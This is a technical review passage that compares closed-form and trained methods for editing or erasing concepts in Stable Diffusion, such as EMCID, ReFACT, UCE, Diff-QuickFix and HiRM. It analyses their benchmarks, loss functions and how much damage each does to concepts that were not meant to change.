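Xiong and colleagues use EMCID to update who is president, erase painters' styles, and correct names for which Stable Diffusion generates the wrong images. For example, they map "snowbird" to "junco", a more popular name for the same bird.

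### One search per concept

In the first stage, EMCID handles each concept separately. It encodes a few template prompts, such as "an image of" followed by the concept's name, and averages the keys at the last subject token. It then searches for an offset $\delta$ to add to the layer's old output at that token, so the new value is $v = W_0k + \delta$.

Two losses guide the search. The text loss is the squared distance between the end-of-text vectors of the source prompt $p$ and the destination prompt $\hat{p}$:

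$$L_{\text{text}} = \lVert E_\delta(p) - E(\hat{p}) \rVert^2,$$

where $E$ gives the end-of-text vector and $E_\delta$ gives it with the offset in place. ReFACT's loss can be low when the edited prompt is merely closer to the target than other texts are. This one reaches zero only when the two vectors coincide.

For the noise loss, EMCID generates images from the destination prompt and adds noise to them. It then runs the denoiser twice on each noisy image $x_t$, once with each prompt, and compares the predictions:

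$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_t,t}\,\lVert \epsilon(x_t, c_\delta(p), t) - \epsilon(x_t, c(\hat{p}), t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise, $t$ is the denoising step, and $c$ stands for all the text vectors the denoiser reads.

EMCID edits only the text encoder, but this search also uses the denoiser, with its weights fixed, because similar text vectors can still produce different images. The text loss covers only one of the 77 vectors. It also treats differences in all directions alike, although a small difference in one direction might make the denoiser produce a different animal while a larger one in another direction might have little effect. The noise loss measures each difference by its effect on the denoiser's prediction. If two prompts led to the same prediction for every noisy image, they would produce the same picture from the same starting noise.

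EMCID adds the noise loss to 0.01 times the text loss and adjusts the offset for 200 steps.

To see what each loss contributes, Xiong and colleagues made 100 edits at once with each loss alone and with both. They scored the images by an image classifier's confidence, from 0 to 1. In the table, replacement is the rise in confidence that the images show the destination.

| Loss | Replacement | Change for untouched concepts |
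|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.518 | −0.204 |
| Text only | 0.513 | −0.143 |
| Both | 0.533 | −0.140 |

The noise loss alone replaces concepts about as well as the text loss but does clearly more damage to other concepts. One possible reason is that a few hundred noisy samples constrain the offset too weakly. An offset longer than necessary would shift every other concept further, since the side effects of the closed-form edit grow in proportion to the offset's length.

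Adding the noise loss to the text loss improves the two scores by only 0.019 and 0.003, and Xiong and colleagues give no margins of error. The argument for using the denoiser is sound, but doing so adds little in practice when words can describe the destination concept.

The denoiser is more useful when the editor has only pictures. EMCID then adds known noise to the pictures and searches for an offset that makes the denoiser predict that noise. Using reference photographs, Xiong and colleagues corrected six kinds of object that Stable Diffusion could not draw properly, though they show this only in example images. ReFACT can also take pictures as targets, although Xiong and colleagues write that earlier closed-form methods cannot. It reduces a picture to a single CLIP vector, while EMCID tests directly whether the denoiser can reconstruct the picture.

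### Writing the offsets into many layers

The second stage puts all the offsets into the batch solution from MEMIT, a method for language models introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). MEMIT finds the change needed at the deepest edited layer and then spreads it roughly equally across the edited layers. The paper's reason for this is that smaller weight changes make an edit more robust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concept needs a change of 11 units. The squared change is 121 if one layer supplies all of it, but totals only 11 if eleven layers supply one unit each and their contributions simply add up.

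EMCID likewise spreads its edits over several layers. By default it edits every MLP except the last, so the change to the model is no longer small. The eleven $W_{proj}$ matrices it edits contain about 26 million weights, more than the 19 million that TIME changes in the denoiser. For artists' styles, EMCID edits four layers, or about 9 million weights.

### Setting the strength

Xiong and colleagues set $\alpha$, the weight on new associations, to 0.5 by default. They found that raising it strengthens the edits but harms unedited concepts more. In their examples, such as changing "timber wolf" to "tiger", the edit worked once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.5, and further increases made little difference.

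The equation predicts this levelling-off. In the earlier two-dimensional example, EMCID's formula with $\alpha = 0.5$ moved the edited key 81% of the way to its target and moved its common neighbour by 0.20. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.6 gives 86% and 0.21, and raising it to 0.9 gives 97% and 0.24. Once the edited key is most of the way to its target, it has little distance left to move, and the neighbour's movement levels off too.

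A higher $\alpha$ also can't make up for a missing source prompt. Erasing "Vincent van Gogh" removed his style from images of several of his works, and the edit carried over to misspellings of his name. But Stable Diffusion still reproduced *The Starry Night*, probably because it has memorised the painting, so Xiong and colleagues had to add the title as a second concept to erase.

### A benchmark with an image classifier

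To test edits at this scale, Xiong and colleagues built the ImageNet Concept Editing Benchmark (ICEB). ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals. ChatGPT wrote prompts describing scenes for these classes, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated images from them. Xiong and colleagues kept a prompt only if a classifier trained on ImageNet gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. That left about 3,300 prompts for 666 classes.

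They drew 300 of these classes at random as sources. For each source, they picked a destination from the five most similar of the other 366 classes, measuring similarity with CLIP's text vectors.

The same classifier then scores the edited model's images on four measures:

- Source Forget is the fall in confidence that images for the source prompt show the source.
- Source2Dest is the rise in confidence that they show the destination, called "replacement" above.
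- Alias2Dest is the same rise for other names of the source, such as "grey wolf" after an edit to "timber wolf".
- Holdout Delta is the change in confidence for classes that the editor left alone, so a negative number means damage.

This is a better test than the two-way choice in the TIME and ReFACT papers, because a misshapen wolf lowers the classifier's confidence and so counts as damage. It also avoids using one CLIP model to evaluate edits to another.

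ICEB is biased, however, toward replacing concepts with similar ones, which probably takes shorter offsets, and shorter offsets do less damage. Changing wolves to tigers, for example, should damage the rest of the model less than changing them to teapots. The benchmark also contains no artists or public figures, the concepts people usually want to edit.

### ReFACT after thirty edits

Xiong and colleagues used ICEB to compare EMCID with other closed-form methods and several fine-tuning methods. EMCID's replacement score stayed high up to 300 edits, while the other methods' scores fell quickly. Its damage to unedited classes stayed relatively small.

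After 30 edits, only models edited with EMCID, ReFACT or ESD-x (a version of ESD that fine-tunes cross-attention) still generated untouched classes well. But ReFACT and ESD-x no longer made their edits reliably, and ReFACT lost many of its edits.

This is hard to reconcile with ReFACT's original tests, where 90 edits in a row worked almost as well as separate ones. The different evaluation methods may explain part of the gap. An image halfway between two concepts can count as a success when those are the only two options, but the classifier will give the intended concept only modest confidence.

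ReFACT's equation may explain more, because it protects the keys of ordinary text during each edit but not the earlier edits. A new edit can therefore shift an earlier one away from its target if their keys overlap. The keys for thirty classes of animals and objects may overlap more than those for a mixed list of politicians, fruit and film characters. EMCID avoids this problem within a batch because it solves for all the edits together. A second batch would bring the problem back unless the editor also protected the first.

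### Correcting 140 names

The second task in ICEB is to correct 140 names, such as "snowbird", for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates the wrong images. UCE needs a list of concepts to preserve, so Xiong and colleagues gave it 200 ImageNet classes.

| Measure | Unedited | UCE | EMCID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, template prompts | – | −0.031 | 0.569 |
| Replacement, free-form prompts | – | −0.076 | 0.345 |
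| Change for untouched concepts | – | −0.746 | −0.145 |
| CLIP score, everyday captions | 26.6 | 12.7 | 26.2 |
| FID, everyday captions | 13.9 | 138.4 | 15.0 |

UCE ruined the model. Its replacement scores are negative because the edited model drew the intended animals and objects even less recognisably than before.

EMCID's FID on everyday captions is close to the unedited model's, but its edits affect other concepts more than this suggests. Confidence can't fall below zero, so UCE's drop of 0.746 means that the unedited model's confidence on the untouched concepts must have averaged at least that much. If both methods were tested on the same concepts, EMCID's drop of 0.145 is between 14% and 19% of the original confidence, which is a substantial loss for classes that weren't meant to change.

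EMCID's edits were also about 40% weaker on free-form prompts than on templates. The search uses only templates, so the average key probably fits longer descriptions less well.

### A thousand artists

Xiong and colleagues followed the UCE paper's set-up for artists' styles, mapping each artist's name to "art" and erasing between one and 1,000 artists. They then tested the edited model on 500 other artists with 2,500 prompts, using CLIP scores and LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look.

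EMCID preserved the other artists only slightly better than UCE below 100 erasures, but much better above 500. EMCID's scores on everyday captions hardly changed even at 1,000 erasures, while UCE had broken down by 500.

These numbers measure only what the model kept. Xiong and colleagues show example images of the erasures, which look successful at every scale. But a method that erased nothing would score perfectly on preservation, so the evidence for 1,000 successful erasures is weaker than the evidence that the rest of the model was preserved.

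### How much of UCE's collapse is due to its list

Xiong and colleagues designed both EMCID and ICEB, the benchmark on which it won. They chose EMCID's layers using ICEB's replacement task at 100 edits, and raised $\alpha$ to 0.6 for the main comparison on that task. They ran the competing methods from the official code and adjusted the learning rates of some, but UCE's replacement edits have no learning rate to adjust.

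UCE's collapse on artists is still real, because Gandikota and colleagues, who created UCE, reported it themselves. When they erased 100 artists, the CLIP score on everyday captions was 30.1, compared with 31.3 for the unedited model. It fell to 21.1 at 500 artists and 16.8 at 1,000, where FID reached 85.5.

However, their experiment changed the number of preserved artists along with the number of erased ones. They used 1,000 artists and preserved all those they did not erase, so erasing 500 left 500 to preserve, and erasing 1,000 left none. In a separate test, they found that erasing just ten artists required preserving at least 500 others to leave the remaining artists almost unaffected. The 200 classes that UCE was given to preserve for the 140 names may therefore have been far too few, although artists and ImageNet classes are not directly comparable.

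A longer list could bring UCE's equation much closer to EMCID's. Gandikota and colleagues show that if the list covers most of the concepts a model knows, their solution becomes MEMIT's, which is also EMCID's at $\alpha = 0.5$. An editor could give UCE the vectors from a large sample of captions instead of a few hundred names. Xiong and colleagues did not test this, so we cannot use their comparison to separate the benefit of editing the text encoder from the benefit of broader protection.

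Even if UCE had a better list, there is good reason to expect the encoder's MLPs to hold more edits than the cross-attention matrices UCE changes. The text vectors that enter cross-attention have 768 entries, so UCE can satisfy at most 768 independent constraints exactly, counting both edits and concepts to preserve. The 1,000 artists already exceed that. Editing 32 matrices doesn't raise this limit, because all of them multiply the same text vectors. EMCID's keys have 3,072 entries, and each edited layer has its own set of keys.

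Xiong and colleagues offer another explanation, that UCE fails to correct names because its equation ignores the denoising process. Their own ablation counts against this, because EMCID worked nearly as well with the text loss alone, which also ignores denoising.

The number of edits is also a poor predictor of when UCE fails. In the same paper, UCE balanced the proportions of men and women in images of 37 professions at once, with an FID of 13.7, almost the same as EMCID's 13.6. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten ImageNet objects together with no list, and the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.0. Yet Xiong and colleagues report that making 50 ImageNet replacements with UCE corrupts the model. Adjusting the gender of a doctor presumably changes the weights much less than turning one animal into another.

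### Single edits and newer models

EMCID loses most of its advantage when it edits only one fact. Xiong and colleagues also tested three methods on the TIME and RoAD datasets, one edit at a time.

| Dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME dataset | ReFACT | 92.1% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| TIME dataset | UCE | 91.5% | 75.6% | 71.7% |
| TIME dataset | EMCID | 81.6% | 81.0% | 73.3% |
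| RoAD | ReFACT | 92.9% | 86.4% | 96.4% |
| RoAD | UCE | 78.2% | 69.3% | 92.1% |
| RoAD | EMCID | 94.1% | 89.7% | 90.6% |

ReFACT has the best specificity on both datasets, perhaps because it changes one layer while EMCID changes eleven. On RoAD, even UCE has slightly better specificity than EMCID, though it generalises far less. ReFACT would be better for updating a single office-holder, and EMCID becomes worthwhile for dozens of changes.

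The published scores all come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The code that Xiong and colleagues released can also edit SDXL, using caption statistics collected from both of its text encoders. They warn that they have not fully tuned the settings for SDXL, and their script for the replacement task supports only Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Later work has tried to reduce the damage to untouched concepts. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Towards Robust and Scalable Knowledge Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that changing one fact can still alter how a model represents other people and things, and that frequent updates make this worse. They penalise such changes and use a null-space projection, which confines an edit to directions orthogonal to the protected keys. EMCID penalises changes in the other directions but does not prevent them.

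The largest erasure tests now cover more than EMCID's 1,000 artists. In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more than 2,000 concepts from several domains. Their method also works on the text side, but it trains an additional module that removes concepts from the encoded prompt instead of solving for new encoder weights.

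## Comparisons by other groups: which edit spares other prompts

Most of the scores for ReFACT, Diff-QuickFix and EMCID come from the people who invented those methods. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Pioneering Reliable Assessment in Text-to-Image Knowledge Editing*, tested ReFACT and EMCID alongside TIME. Lee and colleagues tested Diff-QuickFix alongside UCE and several fine-tuning methods. Both groups also presented their own method, so any lead they report for it deserves some suspicion, but they had no obvious reason to favour one older method over another.

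### Role edits under a stricter judge

Gu and colleagues built a dataset called CAKE, with 100 entries that each give a role to the wrong famous person. One entry makes Apple's Tim Cook the president of the United States. They took the new role-holders from a list of 20 people and checked that Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw all of them, so a failed edit can't be due to the model being unable to draw the person.

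Each entry has fifteen test prompts:

- one with the edited phrase alone
- five that put the phrase in a scene, such as "eating an apple"
- three that paraphrase it, such as "The U.S. president eating strawberries"
- three that combine it with a second edited role
- three about something related that should stay the same, such as "flag of the United States"

TIME and ReFACT count an image as a success if it looks more like the new description than the old one. Gu and colleagues instead require a minimum similarity to the new description. Before the edit, they generate 50 images from the destination prompt, such as "Tim Cook eating an apple", and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their CLIP scores. An image from the edited model passes if it scores at least $\mu - 2\sigma$ against the same prompt. On ReFACT's role edits, this rule agreed with labels from people and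 from two vision-language models better than the comparison between old and new descriptions did.

For a prompt that the edit should not affect, the threshold comes from the unedited model's images for that prompt. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 98% of the unedited model's images should pass, and 96.9% did.

| Method | Phrase alone | In a scene | Paraphrase | Two roles | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
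| Unedited | 0.0% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 96.9% |
| TIME | 3.5% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 4.8% | 85.8% |
| ReFACT | 33.7% | 42.5% | 34.1% | 35.7% | 31.2% |
| EMCID | 82.6% | 48.5% | 39.4% | 40.8% | 20.0% |

TIME has by far the best specificity of the three methods, but only because it changed so little. Gu and colleagues had to adapt it to role edits, as Arad and colleagues had done, and the adapted version hardly ever produced the new person. They did not test UCE, or Diff-QuickFix, whose code was unreleased. CAKE is therefore a good test of ReFACT and EMCID but a poor comparison of text encoder edits with denoiser edits.

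The two text-side methods, ReFACT and EMCID, did badly. After a single edit, about two thirds of ReFACT's images of related things and four fifths of EMCID's failed the test. On RoAD, with the same judge, specificity was 88.9% for ReFACT and 83.5% for EMCID, compared with 96.0% for the unedited model.

The difference most likely comes from the wording of the prompts. When RoAD changes "The Prince of Wales", it checks "Prince Harry", which has a different last token. CAKE checks prompts that reuse the last subject token of the edited phrase. "Flag of the United States" ends in "States", as the president's title does, and "Tesla logo" repeats the last word of "the CEO of Tesla". ReFACT and EMCID both take their keys at that token, so these prompts should produce keys similar to those of the edited phrase.

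This is a known risk of editing the first layer, where the representation of "States" contains little information from its context. It is more surprising for ReFACT, which normally edits roles in layer 7. Even in that layer, the encoder apparently doesn't separate the president from the flag clearly enough. EMCID also edits the earliest MLPs, which could partly explain its lower specificity, though far more of its edits also worked.

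These prompts are hard even for Gu and colleagues' own method, MPE, which never changes the image model. MPE stores the edits in a list and has the language model GPT-3.5 rewrite outdated prompts. Its specificity was only 71.2%. GPT-3.5 can mistakenly turn "flag of the United States" into "Tim Cook".

None of this damage appeared in the tests on everyday captions. FID was 33.4 for the unedited model, 33.4 for ReFACT and 32.7 for a single EMCID edit, and the CLIP score was 0.426 for all three.

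### How the new judge changes ReFACT's lead

The stricter judge lowers ReFACT's scores much more than EMCID's. On RoAD, Arad and colleagues reported 93.4% efficacy for ReFACT, but Gu and colleagues measured 39.1%. For EMCID, its developers reported 94.1%, and Gu and colleagues measured 85.0%.

The way each method searches for the new value may explain this. ReFACT's loss is relative, like the old judge, while EMCID's requires a match with the target. An absolute threshold would therefore favour EMCID. Gu and colleagues describe many of ReFACT's images as plausible attempts that look more like the right person but don't match them.

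The TIME dataset again gives the fairer comparison of the two locations.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.8% | 50.9% | 95.2% |
| TIME | 84.5% | 79.1% | 82.0% |
| ReFACT | 65.4% | 70.9% | 86.3% |
| EMCID | 88.7% | 80.5% | 70.3% |

TIME makes about as many successful edits as EMCID but reduces specificity by roughly half as much (13 points versus 25). ReFACT reduces specificity slightly less than TIME, but fewer of its edits succeed. In Arad and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, ReFACT beat TIME on all three measures, so this part of the case for editing the text encoder depends heavily on who runs the tests.

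The new judge also has a weakness. The unedited model already passes half of the generalisation tests, probably because a picture of an ordinary dog in a park still matches much of "a green dog in a park". The generalisation scores are therefore less impressive than they look, but the specificity scores don't have this problem.

### Accuracy as edits accumulate

Gu and colleagues also put edits from 10, 25, 50 or all of the entries into one model. Their overall score for each dataset was the geometric mean of its measures, which falls sharply if any one measure is very low.

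| Dataset and method | 1 entry | 10 | 25 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAKE, ReFACT | 35.2 | 27.8 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 20.2 |
| CAKE, EMCID | 41.9 | 33.5 | 30.4 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| RoAD, TIME | 44.6 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| RoAD, ReFACT | 57.1 | 53.3 | 48.9 | 43.7 | 36.8 |
| RoAD, EMCID | 78.9 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 66.4 | 62.0 |

On CAKE, about half of the eventual decline in both text-side methods occurs within the first ten entries. The dataset's design may contribute. Its roles fall into ten groups of ten similar roles, such as the chief executives of Tesla, IBM and Microsoft, so many edits have overlapping keys but different destinations.

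On RoAD, the decline is more gradual. After all the edits, ReFACT keeps 64% of its original score and EMCID keeps 79%. EMCID's better result is expected, because it solves for the edits as a batch. Including He and colleagues, two outside groups have now found that ReFACT's edits accumulate damage that the original test did not detect.

TIME often produced pure noise after many edits, while ReFACT and EMCID still produced clean pictures. Gu and colleagues suggest that the encoder's MLPs might therefore be a better place to edit. But TIME does very little to protect other prompts, so a comparison with UCE, given a long list of concepts to preserve, would have been a fairer test of where to edit.

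### Diff-QuickFix on styles and objects

Lee and colleagues compared a text-side edit with UCE on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark built from images of 20 kinds of object in 60 painting styles. The benchmark uses a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on those images, and prompts such as "A Dogs image in Crayon style". After a method removes one style or object, a classifier trained on the same images checks what the model generates.

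In the table, "erased" is the share of images for the removed concept in which the classifier no longer recognises it. "Kept" is the classifier's accuracy on the other styles or objects. HiRM-S is a version of Lee and colleagues' own method, HiRM. ESD fine-tunes the denoiser, while UCE and RECE edit its cross-attention layers in closed form.

| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Object erased | Other objects kept |
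|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix | 96.4% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 98.4% |
| HiRM-S | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 94.3% | 39.4% |
| RECE | 78.4% | 97.6% | 84.2% | 98.4% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 92.2% | 55.8% |

Diff-QuickFix erases nearly as much as UCE and preserves far more of what the model generates for other prompts. This is the strongest evidence from other groups for a closed-form edit to the text encoder, and it agrees with Basu and colleagues' report that the method removes styles and objects with little harm to other concepts.

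UCE's scores are harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues ran Diff-QuickFix and RECE themselves but copied the figures for UCE and ESD from the benchmark's published results. They mention that UCE used a set of concepts to retain but don't say which concepts were in it. UCE depends heavily on this set, so a small or badly chosen one could have caused much of the damage.

RECE's results are another reason for doubt. RECE builds on UCE and adds adversarial steps to make the erasure more thorough, which should, if anything, increase the damage. Yet RECE keeps 98.4% of other objects, while UCE keeps only 39.4%. The two sets of results probably involve different settings.

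UCE also does much better in other tests, so its 39.4% on UnlearnCanvas shouldn't be taken as typical of UCE, let alone of all edits to cross-attention. In a separate set of figures for ten ImageNet objects and three artists, Lee and colleagues report scores on unrelated concepts of 75.0% for UCE and 81.1% for HiRM-S, again copying the baselines from earlier work. In *Double Projections*, a 2026 paper on a rival closed-form method, removing one of ten objects with UCE lowered accuracy on the other nine by an average of only 6.7 points.

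Diff-QuickFix is better compared with RECE, because Lee and colleagues ran both. RECE spares other styles slightly more, but it fails to erase the target about six times as often as Diff-QuickFix does.

The benchmark also averages over many neighbours. Lee and colleagues used 51 styles, so completely losing one of the other 50 would lower the average by only two points. Some styles share a last word, such as "Gorgeous Love" and "Warm Love". CAKE suggests that such pairs are most at risk, but damage to them would barely change the average. The classifier still recognised the images that Diff-QuickFix was supposed to leave alone, but Lee and colleagues noticed small visual inconsistencies in them.

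### Why nudity reverses the ranking

The ranking changes when the concept is nudity. Lee and colleagues used I2P, a set of 4,703 real users' prompts, many of which lead to inappropriate images. The NudeNet detector flags images that contain nudity. In the smaller test described earlier, which used 931 of these prompts, Diff-QuickFix removed most of the nudity but gave clearly worse results on everyday captions.

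In a larger test, they used the full set of risky prompts and 10,000 everyday captions. The shares of flagged images aren't comparable with those for the subset, because NudeNet counted fewer body parts in this test.

| Method | Flagged images | CLIP score, everyday captions | FID, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.80% | 0.315 | – |
| Diff-QuickFix | 2.02% | 0.289 | 6.96 |
| UCE | 0.89% | 0.306 | 9.77 |
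| RECE | 0.57% | 0.277 | 29.65 |
| HiRM-S | 0.66% | 0.306 | 6.75 |

UCE now removes more of the concept than Diff-QuickFix, and the edited model follows everyday captions better. RECE does the most damage to other prompts, although it did little when removing styles and objects.

Diff-QuickFix still has a better FID than UCE. The unedited model has no FID in these results, which suggests that FID here measures the distance from that model's own images. FID compares whole sets of images without checking whether each image matches its caption. If an edited model drew convincing kitchens for bathroom captions and convincing bathrooms for kitchen captions, FID would hardly change, but the CLIP score would fall. Diff-QuickFix's scores are consistent with a model that still generates ordinary-looking pictures but follows its captions less closely. The CLIP score is more relevant than FID for judging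 whether an edit spares other prompts.

Several differences between nudity and a painter's style could explain the reversal. Nudity has no single name, and there is no obvious concept to map it to, as "painting" is for a painter's style. Lee and colleagues used the same nine terms for nudity with every method, and some of those terms also have innocent uses.

Those innocent uses can't account for the whole drop, since few everyday captions contain any of the nine terms. The number of terms may matter too. All keys in the first layer probably share a component, and an edit that sends many terms to one destination tends to change the layer's output for that component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared component makes up a fifth of each key's squared length and that the keys are otherwise perpendicular. With one pair and a negligible ridge penalty, an unrelated key moves 20% as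 far towards the destination as the edited key does. With nine pairs, it moves 69% as far, because the smallest edit that satisfies all nine acts mostly on the shared component.

If Diff-QuickFix received the terms as separate pairs, the edit could have affected captions unrelated to nudity. A covariance or a list of concepts to preserve would limit this effect, but Diff-QuickFix has neither. Removing fifty artists at once would carry the same risk.

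The tests may also explain part of the reversal. UnlearnCanvas uses very simple prompts, and a classifier only has to recognise a horse or a crayon drawing in the resulting image. Everyday captions describe whole scenes, so losing a detail can lower the CLIP score. Lee and colleagues report results on everyday captions only for the nudity edits. Diff-QuickFix's style edits might look somewhat worse on the same test.

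### The same block with a different goal

HiRM, which trains the first block towards a target in the last one, helps to separate the location of an edit from the method. For a prompt that names the concept, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - c\,s_t \rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of token positions, $h_t$ is the vector at position $t$ in the last block, $s_t$ is the target for that position and $c$ is a scale factor. The gradients pass back through the whole encoder, but only the first block's weights change.

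One version of the method, HiRM-R, uses random directions as targets. The other, HiRM-S, uses the vectors of a destination concept, as Diff-QuickFix does. Nudity has no obvious destination, so Lee and colleagues construct one. They take the difference between the vectors of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment", and subtract it from the vectors of a nudity prompt. Neither version uses a list of concepts to preserve.

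To find the best place for the target, Lee and colleagues trained the first block with HiRM-R each time and changed only the target's location. The table shows the results for targets at the attention output of different layers, with CLIP scores multiplied by 100.

| Target layer | Flagged images | CLIP score, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.8% | 31.0 |
| 1 | 3.65% | 25.8 |
| 2 | 1.72% | 27.2 |
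| 3 | 3.76% | 27.5 |
| 9 | 4.40% | 30.1 |
| 10 | 3.54% | 29.5 |
| 11 | 2.47% | 30.1 |

Every version trains the same weights, but targets in the last three layers preserve everyday captions much better than targets in the early layers. The choice among the last three matters less, and most of the differences between them could be noise. When Lee and colleagues repeated the layer 11 experiment with five random seeds, the CLIP score varied from 29.6 to 30.1 and the share of flagged images from 2.0% to 3.3%.

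Using a late target avoids much of the damage that Diff-QuickFix does to other prompts when it removes nudity. In the larger test, Diff-QuickFix lowered the CLIP score by 0.026, while HiRM-S and UCE each lowered it by 0.009. HiRM-S also removed more nudity than either Diff-QuickFix or UCE. An edit to the first block can therefore spare everyday prompts about as well as UCE does, so most of Diff-QuickFix's damage must come from how it edits the block.

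HiRM has no such advantage for styles and objects. HiRM-S and Diff-QuickFix score within about two points of each other on all four UnlearnCanvas measures in the table, and Diff-QuickFix keeps slightly more of the other concepts. Copying a value and solving a single equation, as Diff-QuickFix does, seems to be enough when the concept has a clear name.

The control isn't perfect, because HiRM trains all the matrices in the first block, about seven million weights, while Diff-QuickFix changes 590,000. Some of the improvement could come from adjusting more weights. A closed-form edit to the same block with a searched value, as in ReFACT, would separate the two explanations.

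HiRM also lacks an easy way to combine edits. To erase six styles, Lee and colleagues trained a separate small add-on for each and averaged them. The merged encoder erased 88.3% of the targets but kept only 65.6% of the other styles, compared with 92.7% for HiRM-S after single edits. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the simple averaging. A closed-form method can solve for all six styles together, which is one of its practical advantages.

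### Trained encoders against UCE

More recent methods train the whole text encoder instead of one block. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs explicit prompts with harmless versions of the same scenes. A small second network, the discriminator, learns to classify prompts as explicit or harmless from their token vectors, while the encoder learns to make the two kinds indistinguishable. Another term in the loss keeps the vectors for the harmless prompts close to their original values. TEA trains for about five seconds on 250 pairs to remove nudity.

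Farashah and colleagues compared it with UCE and two other trained encoders, AdvUnlearn and DES. AdvUnlearn trains the encoder against attack prompts that it optimises during training, and DES relies on a large stored set of text vectors. The first two columns of scores below are for removing nudity. The last two are for removing Van Gogh and give the LPIPS difference between images before and after the edit. The unedited model's CLIP score was 31.45.

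| Method | CLIP score, everyday captions | FID, everyday captions | Change to Van Gogh | Change to other artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 31.28 | 11.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| TEA | 30.72 | 13.96 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| DES | 30.48 | 14.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| AdvUnlearn | 29.17 | 14.37 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

UCE disturbs other prompts the least by every measure. It also makes a weaker edit to Van Gogh than TEA does, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. If TEA's two LPIPS values shrank in proportion, a version that changed Van Gogh by 0.25 would still change other artists by 0.11, twice as much as UCE. (LPIPS counts any change to a Van Gogh picture, including one that merely spoils it, so this comparison is rough.)

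The results differ for celebrities. After Farashah and colleagues used TEA to remove ten at once, a face classifier recognised them in fewer than 1% of its images of them. The classifier recognised 100 other celebrities in 82.6% of their images, compared with 89.8% for the unedited model. UCE lost specificity as more celebrities were removed, and AdvUnlearn and DES kept fewer of the other faces than TEA did.

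The three trained encoders differ widely on everyday captions, which again suggests that the method matters at least as much as the location. For example, when Farashah and colleagues had TEA align only the tokens that name the concept instead of all the tokens in the prompt, the CLIP score on everyday captions rose from 30.65 to 30.88 and FID improved, but the edit became easier to get around. Even within one encoder, there is a trade-off between protecting other prompts and removing every trace of the concept.

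This work does not compare TEA directly with ReFACT, Diff-QuickFix or EMCID, so TEA's results are better evidence of what edits at that location can achieve than of how well the closed-form methods perform.

### Newer edits to the denoiser

UCE dates from 2023, and newer denoiser-side methods protect other concepts more strictly. SPEED (2025) limits its changes to directions that don't affect protected concepts. CURE (2025) edits cross-attention using orthogonal representations of concepts. *Double Projections* also belongs to this group when it edits the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion's attention layers.

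UCE puts the concepts to erase and those to preserve into one sum of squared errors, so a preserved concept can still move if that lowers the total. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* makes preservation a strict condition instead. Let $c$ be the vector to erase and $c^*$ its destination. Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span every direction orthogonal to the preserved vectors. With $x = U^\top c$, the change is

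$$\Delta = \frac{W_0(c^* - c)\,x^\top U^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

A preserved vector has no component along $U$, so its output doesn't change, while the edit still maps $c$ exactly to its target. The other projection in the method's name is optional and chooses $c^*$ by projecting $c$ onto a set of safe concepts, which tends to make the edit smaller.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, preserving $u$ in this way moves $k$ fully to its target and leaves $u$ unchanged. But it moves the rare key $r$ by 2.36, compared with 2.03 for the covariance edit. Strictly protecting listed concepts can therefore damage unlisted ones more. A very long list also leaves few directions for the edit, so the method can preserve only the most important directions and accept small errors in the rest.

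On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method removed each of ten ImageNet objects in turn. A classifier still recognised the removed object in 0.8% of images on average, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Accuracy on the other nine objects fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. For five artists' styles, the drops were 0.5 and 1.1 points.

This is a real improvement, but the test favours the method because the nine other objects it measures are the same concepts that the equation protects. UCE's average also includes two failures that have little to do with preservation. Its official code edits only the last token of a phrase, so it changes "ball" in "golf ball" but not "golf". The classifier still recognised a golf ball in 56% of the images.

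The experiment compares the method with UCE, ESD and two other baselines, but not with ReFACT, Diff-QuickFix or EMCID. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Farashah and colleagues include CURE among their baselines. Lee and colleagues use SPEED in combination with HiRM, not as a baseline.

One experiment combined SPEED, which removed 50 celebrities from the denoiser, with HiRM-S, which removed nudity from the text encoder. With SPEED alone, a classifier recognised 88.5% of the celebrities who were supposed to remain. With both edits, it recognised 79.3%. Removing nudity in the text encoder apparently lowered recognition in ordinary portraits by nine points, while the combined model's CLIP score on everyday captions was still 0.304. The experiment is a useful measurement of side effects on people, which everyday captions hardly test, but it doesn't show which of the two locations is better to edit.

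Even strict preservation doesn't keep other images exactly the same, because the vector that reaches cross-attention varies with the word's position and the words before it.

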